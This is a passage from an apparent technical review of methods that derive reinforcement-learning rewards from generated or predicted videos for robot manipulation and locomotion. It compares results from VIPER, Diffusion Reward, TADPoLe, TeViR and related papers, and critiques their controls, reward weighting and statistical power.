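Wang and colleagues ran two tests with less frequent environment rewards. On Bin Picking, the agent received the environment's reward only every 64 steps, and GenReward still came first. This reward, which they call sparse, arrives four times per episode and so is more informative than one given only for success. Meta-World Reach is the better test because only success earned a reward, and GenReward raised the success rate there from 25% to 85%. But Reach is one of the simplest tasks in the benchmark, so there is little evidence about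 how GenReward performs on a hard task where only success is rewarded.

### When the generated video is wrong

Wang and colleagues trained a Pick Place agent on goal videos in which objects teleported. The agent reached a return of 574 ± 98, compared with 796 for normal goal videos and 454 for the dense reward alone, so the faulty videos gave about a third of the improvement that normal ones did. The reward may depend on the general course of the video and be little affected by errors in detail, or almost any goal video might have helped a little. Training with a goal video of an unrelated task would distinguish these explanations.

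CLIP can also choose the wrong frame from a good video. In a generated video of a robot picking up an apple, its top-ranked frame showed an incomplete grasp, while the second-ranked frame showed a successful one. The agent still did better than with the dense reward alone.

In these tests, the dense reward could guide the agent whenever the video was misleading. *TeViR* offers a harder test, because its main version uses no environment reward. Its video model, trained on 30 expert videos per task from each of three camera angles, generates eight key frames. At each step, the reward depends on three things:

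- how closely the current image resembles the best-matching key frame that the agent has reached so far
- how far along the sequence that key frame is
- whether the image resembles the last key frame closely enough to count as success

The method adds an RND exploration bonus to these rewards. The agent must reach the key frames in order, so it can't earn progress reward by skipping a step such as grasping the handle.

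*TeViR* replaced some of the key frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones and compared the result with UniPi, which works out actions directly from the generated frames and carries them out without correction. The table gives success rates on two Meta-World tasks, pressing a handle sideways and closing a window.

| Wrong frames out of eight | TeViR, handle | TeViR, window | UniPi, handle | UniPi, window |
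|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Learning from a video by trial and error is safer than copying it, because the agent can find its own way past a bad frame. TeViR still failed most of the time when two of the eight frames were wrong. Its requirement that the agent match key frames in order probably contributes, since the agent can't advance past a key frame that none of its images resemble.

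Random noise did less damage. With noise at 1% of the signal's power, TeViR still succeeded at least 90% of the time on both tasks. With noise at 10%, its success rate fell to 6.7% on the handle and 56.7% on the window. For this kind of reward, it matters more that the video shows the right events than that it is sharp.

The simulator can also correct some physical errors. *NIL* (Albaba, Li et al., 2025) trained simulated robots to walk by imitating videos from commercial and open generators that were not fine-tuned. The reward uses a video-recognition network to compare short clips, measures how well the robot's silhouette overlaps with the one in the video, and penalizes jerky movements, dragging feet and tilting. A robot in the simulator can't float or pass one leg through the other, even if the video shows it, so it learns the nearest movement that physics allows.

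Across five video generators, a humanoid robot's walking score ranged from 366.5 (Stable Video Diffusion) to 396.1 (Kling), where an expert scores 400. Albaba and colleagues conclude that a video has to look plausible but doesn't have to be physically correct, because Pika came second with 385.9 despite its known physical errors. The scores support this only weakly, because an agent trained with the movement penalties and no video scored 363.6, so the score hardly distinguishes a good reference video from none. A comparison with human motion-capture data is more informative. The mismatch fell from 93.5 with the penalties alone to 46.4 with the full reward, so the video did make the walk more humanlike.

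### Rewarding the movement of objects

Another way to deal with faulty videos is to compare only how the objects move. In *GenFlowRL* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that visual artefacts destabilise a reward computed from whole frames, so they fine-tune AnimateDiff to generate the paths of points on the object instead. On five Meta-World tasks, agents learned faster with this reward than with VIPER or Diffusion Reward. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the GenFlowRL reward also uses the gripper's distance from the object and the completion of subgoals, both taken from the simulator.

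These paths are two-dimensional, so they can miss rotation towards or away from the camera. *Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recovers three-dimensional paths from an ordinary generated video. It leaves the robot out of the starting image because general-purpose video models are better at showing human hands than robots. One network then estimates the depth in each frame, and another tracks points on the object.

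For reinforcement learning, one part of the reward encourages the robot to move its hand towards the object, and the other measures the object's progress along the generated path. If the points on a door are closest to where they were in frame 30 of a 40-frame movement, the progress term is 0.75. The robot can use any grip or posture that moves the door along that path.

Dharmarajan and colleagues compared this reward with a hand-written one on a simulated door, using 100 random door positions for each of three robots.

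| Robot | Hand-written reward | Reward from generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | 99 | 100 |
| Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm | 99 | 100 |
| GR1, a humanoid | 96 | 94 |

This is the clearest case of a generated video replacing a hand-written reward, since the agent received no other information about the task. But it is only one task, and both rewards are so close to the maximum that the test couldn't reveal a small difference in quality.

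The quality of the video still matters. Dharmarajan and colleagues ran 60 trials on real robots, planning the movements instead of learning them. Of the 20 attempts that failed, 12 did so because of the generated video. In six of those, an object changed shape or a new one appeared. When the task was to open a toaster oven, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with videos from Veo 3, 4 with Kling 2.1 and 2 with Wan2.1. The two weaker models sometimes showed the oven door turning around the wrong axis. Tracking objects doesn't help with this kind of error, because the path is impossible, and a reward based on it would encourage the agent to pull the door in a direction it can't move.

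More recent work on robot hands combines generated videos with a physical simulation of the same scene. *Grounding Generated Video Plans in Simulation Towards Versatile Dexterous Controllers* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to track the movements of the hand and the object. It also varies the hand's approach and the object's path, so the controller doesn't depend on a single generated trajectory. *Gen2Dex* (2026) likewise treats the video as a guide to behaviour without assuming its physics is accurate.

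## Adding exploration and success signals, and measuring what the video model contributes

Most of the agents described so far received an exploration bonus, a reward from the environment, or both, in addition to the diffusion model's reward. Their scores reflect the combined signals, so measuring the diffusion model's contribution requires further comparisons.

| Method and test | Reward from the generative model | Exploration bonus | Reward from the environment |
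|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, original tests | Likelihood | Plan2Explore or RND | None |
| Diffusion Reward | Entropy | RND, except on one task | Success signal |
| TADPoLe, Humanoid and Dog | Alignment and reconstruction | None | None |
| TADPoLe, Meta-World | Alignment and reconstruction | None | Success signal, doubled |
| TeViR, main version | Similarity to key frames | RND | None |
| GenReward, main tests | Similarity to a goal video | None | Dense hand-written reward |

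The success signal is the sparse reward for completing the task.

A reward term's contribution is the difference in performance between an agent trained on the full reward mixture and one trained on the same mixture without that term. The right control for Diffusion Reward is therefore an agent trained on the success signal and the RND bonus. If the control used only the success signal, the video model's measured contribution would include the effect of the bonus.

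### Weight and influence

Huang and colleagues add up three terms:

r = (1 − α) · r(entropy) + α · r(RND) + β · r(success)

They set α = 0.95 and β = 1 on nine of their ten tasks. The entropy term, the only one that depends on the expert videos, therefore has a weight of 0.05.

The term can still matter because it influences the policy through the differences it creates between behaviours, and these depend on its scale as well as its weight. For example, an agent learning to open a door might hold its hand near the handle or wave it about. Waving produces unfamiliar images, which lower the entropy score and raise the bonus.

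| Term | Near the handle | Waving | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (standardised) | −2 | −10 | 0.05 | 0.40 in favour of the handle |
| RND bonus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.08 in favour of waving |

With these invented numbers, the entropy term has about five times the influence of the bonus, despite its smaller weight. If the bonus were 50 times larger, it would favour waving by 3.8 and far exceed the entropy term's effect, even with the same weights.

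Standardising the entropy score isn't enough to balance it against the other reward terms, because the score can still fall arbitrarily low on an untrained agent's footage.

The balance between the rewards also shifts during training. The RND bonus shrinks, while the entropy reward for a given situation stays the same apart from sampling noise. The success signal adds nothing until the agent first completes the task. After that, each step that earns it adds 1, as much as a rise of 20 standard deviations in the entropy score. If the mixture works as intended, the video model matters most during the search for the first success.

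### Changing or removing one term

Huang and colleagues varied α between 0 and 1 on Door and Hammer. Performance was best around 0.95 and dropped significantly towards both ends.

At α = 1, the entropy term disappears, leaving only the bonus and the success signal. The bonus's weight rises only from 0.95 to 1, so this setting is close to an ideal control. It is also the RND baseline in the paper's main results. The drop in performance at α = 1 is the best evidence in the paper that the video model helps, although the ablation had only three runs per setting.

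The drop at α = 0 is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent without the bonus gets stuck in a local optimum. But setting α to 0 also raises the entropy weight from 0.05 to 1, while the success signal keeps its weight of 1. A successful step is then worth one standard deviation of entropy instead of 20, so holding a predictable pose can compete with finishing the task. Testing an agent with an entropy weight of 0.05 and no bonus would help separate the two explanations.

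Huang and colleagues changed the mixture only for Pen, setting α to 0 because a large exploration bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen. The Pen agent therefore trained on the entropy term at full weight plus the success signal, so its proper control is an agent trained on the success signal alone. Choosing this setting took some knowledge of the task, which someone applying the method to a new task might not have.

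Lowering β too far hurt performance, and removing the success signal reduced it dramatically, though less so on Door. Huang and colleagues suggest that an open door is a novel sight, so the bonus partly substitutes for the success signal. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because in the main experiments the bonus and the success signal together still did poorly on Door. Perhaps the entropy term brings the hand to the handle, and the bonus then rewards what happens when the hand pulls.

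*TeViR*, a paper by another group, reran Diffusion Reward and found a similar dependence on the success signal. Without it, Diffusion Reward failed to solve most of eight Meta-World tasks within 2 million steps. On Door Close, one of the easier tasks, the agent learned to close the door and later lost the ability.

TeViR's own reward was also less stable without the simulator's success signal, and it no longer reached 100% on tasks such as pressing a button. The substitute for that signal is a match with the last key frame, which requires someone to choose a similarity threshold. The threshold varies between 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the task.

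Apart from providing rewards, expert videos might also help by giving the policy better visual features. Huang and colleagues tested this on Hammer, with five runs per method, by giving the policy a pretrained image encoder instead of a learned reward. One version used an existing pretrained representation and the other used a VQ-GAN. Both still had difficulty with the task, and Diffusion Reward did better, so better features alone don't account for the gain, at least on Hammer.

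### How far the success signal gets by itself

An appendix to the TADPoLe paper includes a useful control in which Luo and colleagues trained agents on the success signal alone for all 12 of their Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per task.

| Reward | Average over 12 tasks | Average over the 10 tasks in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 50.6% | 60.7% |
| Success signal and TADPoLe | 42.2% | 50.6% |
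| Success signal and CLIP | 20.8% | 25.0% |

The 60.7% figure averages their results on the individual tasks. Leaving out the two unsolved tasks raises every average. The table lists 50.6% twice by coincidence, once for TADPoLe in the main results and once for the success signal in the appendix. These two averages cover different sets of tasks, and on the same tasks TADPoLe is 8 to 10 points behind.

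Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the 8.4-point gap between the 12-task averages, because the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 3 points for that gap. Most of the gap comes from five tasks.

| Task | Success signal only | Success signal and TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 0% | 40.0% |
| Soccer | 12.7% | 25.0% |
| Button Press | 86.7% | 73.0% |
| Window Open | 94.3% | 74.0% |
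| Coffee Push | 46.3% | 18.6% |
| Drawer Open | 74.7% | 45.3% |
| Window Close | 93.0% | 30.0% |

On the other five tasks, the two rewards were within a point of each other.

One possible reason extra information can make an agent worse is that the dense reward favors something other than finishing the task. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the doubled success signal adds 2 for every step on which the window is closed. The text reward is 0.8 per step while the hand hovers in front of the window and 0.5 otherwise. Hovering for the whole episode gives a total of 160, while taking 180 steps to close the window gives only 0.5 × 200 + 2 × 20 = 140. Closing the window gives a higher total only if the agent does it in fewer than 170 steps, and an agent that has settled into hovering may never get that fast. With the success signal alone, hovering gives no reward, so even a slow success is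 better.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the success signal has the higher average and make two points in reply. The first is that adding the CLIP reward lowered the average far more than adding TADPoLe did, which makes TADPoLe the better text reward. That is true, but it doesn't show that adding either is worthwhile when a success signal is available.

The other argument for TADPoLe is that it solves more tasks, with some success on nine compared with eight for the success signal alone. The extra task is Door Open, where TADPoLe reached 40% and both alternatives scored zero. A dense reward ought to help on a task like this, because an agent that never opens the door doesn't receive the success signal.

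The evidence is weak, though. If the 40% came from four successful runs out of ten, chance would put all four successes in the TADPoLe group about 4% of the time, and Door Open is the most favourable of 12 comparisons. The same standard would also credit CLIP with an advantage on Lever Pull, where it was the only method with any success (11.3%).

These findings don't affect TADPoLe's results on poses and walking, where the agent had no success signal. On Meta-World, though, both the TADPoLe and CLIP rewards lowered the average, TADPoLe's by less.

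Without a control agent trained on the success signal alone, a visual reward can look better than it is. *MVR* (2026), which uses a vision–language model as its source of reward, compares agents trained on Meta-World with three different rewards: the dense hand-written reward, the dense reward plus the visual reward, and the success signal plus the visual reward. The agents with the success signal did about as well on average as those with only the dense reward. *MVR* therefore claims that the visual reward can compensate for a missing dense reward. But the test doesn't include the control, so we can't tell whether the visual reward contributed anything.

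A dense reward can also be easy to beat. On the hammer task in the same test, agents with the visual reward succeeded 20% of the time when they also had the dense reward, and 90% when they had the success signal instead.

### Conflicting results for Diffusion Reward

Four groups have published tests of Diffusion Reward, and they disagree about whether it helps.

| Source | Environment reward | Diffusion Reward compared with its control |
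|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Success signal | Better on Meta-World and Adroit, with an RND control |
| *TeViR* | Success signal | Better on some harder Meta-World tasks, without an RND control |
| Li and colleagues | Success signal | Much worse on Meta-World and ManiSkill, with an RND control |
| Wang and colleagues | Dense, or success signal on Reach | Better on two tasks, close to zero on two |

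The results in *TeViR* are the most favourable from outside the original group. Diffusion Reward made progress on opening a door and a drawer, where agents with only the success signal had great difficulty, and its results varied less between runs. But those agents had no exploration bonus, so some or all of the improvement could come from RND.

Wang and colleagues' results for Diffusion Reward are the most erratic. It did well on Hopper Stand but scored 28 on Walker Walk and 0 on Adroit Door, which was one of its best tasks in the original paper. The learning algorithm is unlikely to explain the difference from the original paper, because both groups appear to have used DrQ-v2.

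The training videos might matter more. Huang and colleagues never tested the Control Suite, so there was no original setup to follow for walking or hopping, and Wang and colleagues describe their videos only as expert videos. The entropy score also covers the whole frame, so any difficulty in predicting the suite's distracting backgrounds would lower the reward however well the agent moved. But the backgrounds can't explain the zero on Adroit Door, which is not in the suite, and Hopper Stand did well even though it is.

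The most likely cause is a different mix of reward terms. In their main paper, Wang and colleagues describe Diffusion Reward as the negative entropy and mention neither the RND bonus nor the success signal. *TeViR* and *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) describe it as entropy plus the success signal, without the bonus. These descriptions are short summaries, and the software may have included every term. But an agent trained on Door without the bonus would be in the α = 0 setting, which did badly in the original ablation.

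The size of the drop on Walker Walk also suggests that the mixture caused it. If the agent had received the full dense reward plus a small, useless entropy term, it should still have scored near 640, its score with the environment's reward alone. A score of 28 suggests that the agent didn't receive the dense reward, or that the entropy term was large or noisy enough to mask it.

The rerun by Li and colleagues is a more serious challenge because it kept most of Diffusion Reward's original design. VIPER fell behind the control in this rerun, and Diffusion Reward did even worse. Its final success rate was 13.1% on Meta-World and 30.8% on ManiSkill, less than half the control's rate on both benchmarks. Only one of the 12 Meta-World agents trained with Diffusion Reward finished with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with six in the control group.

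Diffusion Reward didn't speed up learning either. On Meta-World, it needed an average of 92% of the training budget to reach 80% success, while the control needed 68%. These averages count tasks that never reached 80% success as 100%.

Li and colleagues also used a newer version of Meta-World and different tasks. The shared weights that may have hurt VIPER could also have hurt Diffusion Reward, because Huang and colleagues had chosen 0.05 for the entropy term after testing alternatives, and a larger weight could have done the same kind of harm as α = 0.

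Their analysis of recorded videos suggests another problem. This version of Diffusion Reward depended strongly on how the scene looked and hardly at all on the order of events. Shuffling nearby frames of expert Meta-World videos changed the reward by only 0.6%, and shuffling longer chunks changed it by 0.5%. Turning the camera by 8 degrees changed it by 44.7%, and heavy changes in lighting changed it by 39.3%. The same may be true of the original model, since it worked about as well with a single frame of context as with two.

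Li and colleagues also used the rewards to label recorded attempts by a real robot, then trained policies on the labeled data. Policies trained with Diffusion Reward succeeded in 8 of 30 trials (26.7%) and those trained with VIPER in 5 of 30 (16.7%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include a policy trained with the success signal alone, so it can't show whether either reward was useful.

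These results support a narrower claim than the original paper makes. The entropy term probably helped on Door and Hammer with the mixture that Huang and colleagues tuned. There is no good independent evidence that it adds anything to a success signal and an exploration bonus elsewhere, and the reruns suggest that it can do harm when the mixture is poorly chosen.

TADPoLe also did badly in tests by another group, performing worse than the other methods in Wang and colleagues' main experiments with DreamerV3. On Bin Picking, the TADPoLe agent never touched the puck, while the Diffusion Reward agent picked it up and moved it away from the target.

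### Baselines for a new result

Most of these disagreements would be easier to resolve if papers included a few more training runs. For a new reward from a video model, the useful ones are:

- The success signal alone, with the same algorithm, tasks and training budget. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* includes this baseline along with Meta-World's latest dense reward, so readers can see where the learned reward falls between them.
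- The success signal with the exploration bonus, keeping the bonus at the weight it has in the full mixture.
- The bonus alone, if the method is supposed to work without any reward from the environment. The Door result shows that novelty can partly stand in for success.
- A shuffled prompt, for rewards that depend on text. The agent that should close a window trains with "pulling a lever" instead. If it learns almost as well, the meaning of the prompt is contributing little.
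- A shuffled reward, in which each step receives a learned reward from a random step in another episode. This keeps the average and spread of the reward but breaks its connection to behaviour. It would also test Huang and colleagues' suggestion that randomness in the reward helps exploration. Shuffling within one episode isn't enough, because the total stays the same and still separates good episodes from bad ones.
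- A record of how large each term is during training, and separately tuned weights for each competing reward.
- Enough runs. On tasks where each run either succeeds completely or fails, as often happened with TADPoLe, the standard deviation between runs can be about 45 points. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of 37 points with three runs each and 20 points with ten. It takes about 40 runs each before a gap of 20 points equals two standard errors. If the claim concerns an average over many tasks, fewer runs per task are enough.

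## Using the reward on tasks the model has not seen

A reward model saves more work if it covers tasks missing from its training videos, because nobody has to film an expert doing each one. Researchers call this generalisation, but the word covers several claims. A model trained on videos of a robot arm closing doors and pushing mugs might give a useful reward when the same arm has to open a drawer, which is a new task in a familiar scene. It might still work with a different robot or in a changed scene. Or it might produce a reward for a behaviour that nobody filmed, based on a sentence describing it.

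The main tests differ in what was new to the model and in how the agent could tell which task to do.

| Test | New to the model | In the training videos | What identifies the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Reward on Meta-World | Task and objects | Robot arm and table | Success signal |
| VIPER on RLBench | Pairing of arm and task | The arm, and the task on another arm | Task label |
| Adapted AnimateDiff on Meta-World | Task and its description | Robot arm and table | Sentence, possibly with a success signal |

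### A new task in a familiar scene

Huang and colleagues trained Diffusion Reward on seven Meta-World tasks: closing a door, pulling a lever, turning a dial, pushing a mug, unplugging a peg, fitting a nut onto a peg and reaching a target. They then applied it to other Meta-World tasks without further training.

They first scored recorded trajectories of varying quality from 15 unseen tasks. Expert-like behaviour scored higher than poor behaviour, but the gap was smaller than on the training tasks. They describe this as an overall trend and give no figures for individual tasks, so a few of the 15 could show the opposite.

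In the more demanding test, agents trained with the reward on five unseen tasks, with four runs each, and later on three more, with five runs each. All agents received the success signal. The comparison agents received it alone, with an RND bonus, or with VIPER's reward.

Huang and colleagues report that Diffusion Reward clearly beat every alternative on the first five tasks. VIPER did worse on most of them, especially where the arm had to open something. The researchers chose the three additional tasks at random, and their claims about these are more modest. Diffusion Reward beat VIPER on most tasks, but the only advantage they mention over RND is faster early progress on Reach Wall, where a wall stands in the arm's way. Randomly chosen tasks better represent what a new user would encounter, so the typical benefit is probably smaller than the first five tasks suggest. The size of the benefit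 is hard to state because the paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table.

A reward with no description of the task can help with a new one, probably because manipulation tasks have a lot in common. The arm moves steadily towards an object, makes contact, then pushes or pulls. A model that predicts the next frame from the last two can learn these movements without information about their purpose. If the arm flails, the next frame becomes harder to predict and the reward drops. The entropy reward therefore narrows the RND bonus's search to movements that resemble an expert's. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results.

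Huang and colleagues also trained AMP's discriminator on Door Close, froze it and used it as the reward for Drawer Open. The agent did fairly well, although Diffusion Reward did better. Huang and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise an arm reaching for an object. If so, what the tasks share may be as simple as reaching, which may also account for much of Diffusion Reward's benefit on new tasks. A control agent rewarded only for moving the gripper towards the object would show how much of that benefit comes from something else.

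The reward can't specify the goal. Suppose a drawer is half open and the task is to open it fully. Pulling and pushing can both be smooth and predictable, so the entropy reward may be the same for either. It could even be higher for pushing, since the training videos include closing a door but not opening one. If pushing the drawer shut scores −1 and pulling it open scores −3, pushing gains an advantage of 0.1 per step after the entropy term is weighted by 0.05. The success signal adds 1 per step once the drawer is open, which outweighs that advantage, but only after the agent has opened the drawer at least once.

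Without a success signal, Diffusion Reward performed poorly even when it had expert videos to learn from, and *TeViR* reports the same for VIPER. The results on unseen tasks therefore support using Diffusion Reward to guide exploration when a separate signal defines success.

Standardisation is also less reliable on a new task, because there are no expert videos of it and the mean and standard deviation must come from other tasks. Suppose they are −40 and 5, while an expert at the new task would average −60 because the model predicts the new object poorly. Expert behaviour would then receive −4 instead of about 0. This constant shift does no harm if all episodes have the same length. But if scores on the new task also vary twice as much, the entropy term has twice its intended influence relative to the bonus and the success signal.

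### A known task on another arm

In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues tested VIPER's generalisation with two robot arms, the Sawyer and the Franka. They trained one video model on RLBench demonstrations of 23 tasks by the Sawyer and 30 by the Franka, with 20 tasks in both sets. The videos covered 33 different tasks but left out 13 of the 66 possible pairings of arm and task, ten with the Sawyer and three with the Franka.

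The model receives a task label, which selects a set of learned adjustments inside the network. To score an arm on a task that only the other arm performs in the training videos, the experimenter supplies the label the model learned from the other arm's videos. The camera images show which arm is present.

Escontrela and colleagues tested this with the Franka arm on a task involving a saucepan. From a single starting frame, the model generated a reasonable video of the Franka doing the task. It also assigned a higher likelihood to expert videos of the Franka doing the task than to random movements. An agent trained with the VIPER reward learned a task with the Franka even though the model had no demonstrations of that arm doing it.

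This result is useful for anyone with a large but incomplete set of demonstrations, but the evidence is a single learning curve with no comparison agent. The likelihood test is also easy to pass, because a model trained on 30 Franka tasks could assign low likelihood to random movements just by learning how that arm normally moves. A second agent with the label of an unrelated task would be a better control, for the same reason that a shuffled prompt is a useful one.

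Escontrela and colleagues call this result "cross-embodiment generalisation", which suggests more than the test shows. The model had already seen the Franka arm and the saucepan task separately, and the test required it to combine them. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent a thicker body than any in the expert videos, unmodified VIPER failed.

The labels also limit which tasks a user can request, because a task missing from both arms' videos has no trained label. Diffusion Reward needs no label, so it can be applied to such a task, but it can't specify what the agent should achieve.

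It can be difficult for one reward model to cover many tasks, even ones it was trained on. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a single VIPER model provided the reward for all 15 tasks, whereas AMP did far worse with expert videos from all the tasks than with videos from only the task being learned. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that AMP's discriminator may learn to reject every frame of the current task, which leaves the agent with no useful signal.

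There is less evidence about new scenes. In the button-pressing test on a real robot, Huang and colleagues found the policy trained with Diffusion Reward handled a new button position better. But the reward model had only labelled existing recordings, so the test doesn't show how the model would score footage from a new scene. The sensitivity to small camera turns that Li and colleagues found is a reason for caution.

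### Adapting a text-to-video model to the robot's world

To reward behaviour that matches a new instruction, a model must connect words with behaviour. The models that TADPoLe uses learned this connection from captioned images and videos, but they were not trained on the particular robot and scene. Luo, Zeng and colleagues tested ways to add information about the robot and scene without losing what the model had learned from the internet.

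They started with AnimateDiff, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and took expert videos from the same seven Meta-World tasks that Huang and colleagues used for Diffusion Reward. They adapted the model in four ways and used each version to compute the Video-TADPoLe reward.

| Method | Data from the robot's environment | What the training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 25 captioned expert videos for each of seven tasks | AnimateDiff's motion module |
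| Subject customisation | 20 captioned still images | The image network and text encoder |
| Probabilistic adaptation | The same videos as direct fine-tuning | A separate small model, while AnimateDiff stays fixed |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | The same videos as direct fine-tuning | A separate small model, while AnimateDiff stays fixed |

Subject customisation uses DreamBooth, a technique that trains the model further on captioned still images of the robot. The captions include a rare word as the robot's name, and training links this word to the robot's appearance. Because the images contain no movement, everything the model has learned about movement still comes from its original training.

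For probabilistic adaptation, Luo, Zeng and colleagues trained a small video model with about 109 million parameters on the robot videos. They designed it to work on the same compressed frames as AnimateDiff, so that the two models' noise predictions could be added. The combined prediction is

ε̃ = ε̂_S(∅) + α · (ε̂_S(y) + γ · ε̂_L(y) − ε̂_S(∅))

where ε̂_S is the small model's prediction, ε̂_L is the large model's, y is the prompt and ∅ means no prompt. The number α controls how strongly the prompt affects the result, and γ is the weight of the large model. Inverse probabilistic adaptation, which Luo, Zeng and colleagues introduced, swaps the two models:

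ε̃ = ε̂_L(∅) + α · (ε̂_L(y) + γ · ε̂_S(y) − ε̂_L(∅))

Adding noise predictions roughly corresponds to multiplying probability distributions, so a video is likely only if it is plausible under both models. In the standard version, the small model mainly guides generation and the large one adds general knowledge. The inverse version swaps these roles, and the small model adds details of the robot's environment.

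Unless its output is rescaled, the formula can inflate the alignment term of a reward. Luo, Zeng and colleagues list α = 2.5 and γ = 0.5 for generating videos with the inverse version. With these values, if both models predict the noise perfectly with and without the prompt, the formula gives 2.25 times the true noise. Subtracting the large model's unconditional prediction would leave an alignment term of about 1.56, even though the prompt made no difference. That term was 0.0004 in the earlier example of a TADPoLe reward. A reimplementation should divide the combined prediction by 1 + αγ or check that the software already rescales it.

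### Results on nine Meta-World tasks

Luo, Zeng and colleagues trained agents on nine tasks, seven of which were not in the adaptation data. The table shows average success rates over three runs, in per cent. The "small model" column shows results for the small model without AnimateDiff.

| Task | Unmodified AnimateDiff | Small model | Fine-tuned | Customised | Probabilistic | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
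| Door Close (in the data) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Door Open | 0 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 65.6 |
| Window Close | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 98.9 |
| Window Open | 31.1 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Drawer Close | 98.9 | 74.4 | 95.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the other four | 23.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| Average of all nine | 39.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 40.2 | 68.3 |

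The other four tasks are opening a drawer, pushing a mug (also in the data), shooting a football into a net and pressing a button.

Inverse probabilistic adaptation had by far the highest average and was the only method with some success on every task. It also raised the average from 37.5% to 65.2% with a second video model, AnimateLCM.

Direct fine-tuning made the model worse overall. On the drawer-opening and button-pressing tasks, agents trained with the unmodified model succeeded in about a third of runs, while those trained with the fine-tuned model never succeeded. With so few runs, this could be chance, but fine-tuning on a few videos may also have erased some of the model's general knowledge, a risk Luo, Zeng and colleagues warn of.

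Subject customisation did surprisingly well for a method that needs only 20 still images, but it beat the unmodified model by just 4 points, and most of that gain came from one task, Window Close. It did worse than the unmodified model on the mug, drawer and button tasks.

The large gap between the two probabilistic versions probably reflects how each handles text. The small model was trained on only seven short task names, such as "door close", so it has to extrapolate when the prompt is "door open", and its output dominates in the standard version. In the inverse version, AnimateDiff mainly handles the text. The weights may also contribute to the gap. In the published settings for generating videos, the supporting model has a weight of 0.1 in the standard version and 0.5 in the inverse version, so the inverse version mixes the two models more evenly.

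A model that predicts realistic videos does not necessarily provide a good reward. Luo, Zeng and colleagues added heavy noise to real Meta-World videos and had each model remove it. They then measured how closely the results matched real videos using the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), where lower is better. On unseen tasks, the small model had the best score, 610, and the unmodified AnimateDiff had the worst, 2,643. Yet agents trained with the small model's reward had a lower average success rate than those trained with AnimateDiff's. The Video-TADPoLe reward depends on how the prompt changes the prediction, and a model can reconstruct a scene well while responding poorly to an unfamiliar prompt.

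With three runs per task, the individual results are imprecise. The inverse version's result on Door Open, 65.6 ± 56.8, matches two runs with 98.4% success and one with 0%. The ± values also aren't comparable across methods, because the standard deviations come from different formulas. On Window Close, the table lists 33.3 ± 47.1 for the unmodified model and 33.3 ± 57.7 for probabilistic adaptation, although both results correspond to one perfect run and two failures.

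### What the adapted reward adds to a success signal

Inverse probabilistic adaptation had the best average, 68.3%, but this is only slightly higher than what agents achieved without a video model's reward. In the original TADPoLe experiments, agents that received only the success signal averaged about 67% on the same nine tasks.

The interpretation of this result depends on whether the agents trained with the adapted models also received a success signal. Luo, Zeng and colleagues say they followed the original setup, which included that signal on Meta-World, but they describe the agents as maximising the text-based reward. If the agents had the success signal, adaptation mostly repaired the harm done by the unadapted text reward and, on average, added almost nothing beyond that. If they didn't, a sentence and 175 videos of mostly different tasks completely replaced the success signal, which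 would be a major result. Training the same agents with the success signal alone, and with the text reward alone, would settle the question.

Door Open provides the strongest evidence that the video models' reward makes a real contribution. None of the ten agents trained with only the success signal learned the task. With inverse probabilistic adaptation, about two of three runs succeeded using AnimateDiff, and all three succeeded using AnimateLCM. This difference is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for Door Open being the most favourable of nine tasks. The training videos showed a door closing, so the models had been trained on the right object but with the opposite instruction. Door Open is therefore a good test of whether the wording of the prompt matters. The most useful further control would be an agent trained on the same task with the prompt for closing the door.

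### Walking and new movements

The adaptation data for the Humanoid and Dog included walking, so the scores below measure adaptation to a familiar behaviour. The highest possible return is 300, and each result is an average over five runs.

| Version | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified AnimateDiff | 145.8 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| Small model | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 29.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 111.5 ± 106.4 | 44.6 ± 44.3 |
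| Subject customisation | 174.7 ± 42.7 | 117.9 ± 49.7 |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.9 |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 92.6 ± 51.1 | 88.7 ± 9.0 |

Subject customisation came first on both tasks. Its gain is about 2.6 standard errors on the Dog but about one standard error on the Humanoid, so the Humanoid gain could easily be chance. It makes sense that still images helped, because AnimateDiff already had plenty of information about how people and dogs walk, but not about how these simulated bodies look.

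The Humanoid almost completely failed to learn to walk from the small model's reward, and combining the small model with AnimateDiff gave a worse reward on that task than AnimateDiff alone. Inverse adaptation therefore depends on the small model being good enough. Luo, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a larger in-domain model might do better.

In the paper's experiments, direct fine-tuning worked best for new movements, although it had done poorly on Meta-World. For example, a dog learned to jump from the prompt "a dog jumping", even though the adaptation data had no jumping. These behaviours have no true reward function, so the evidence is visual.

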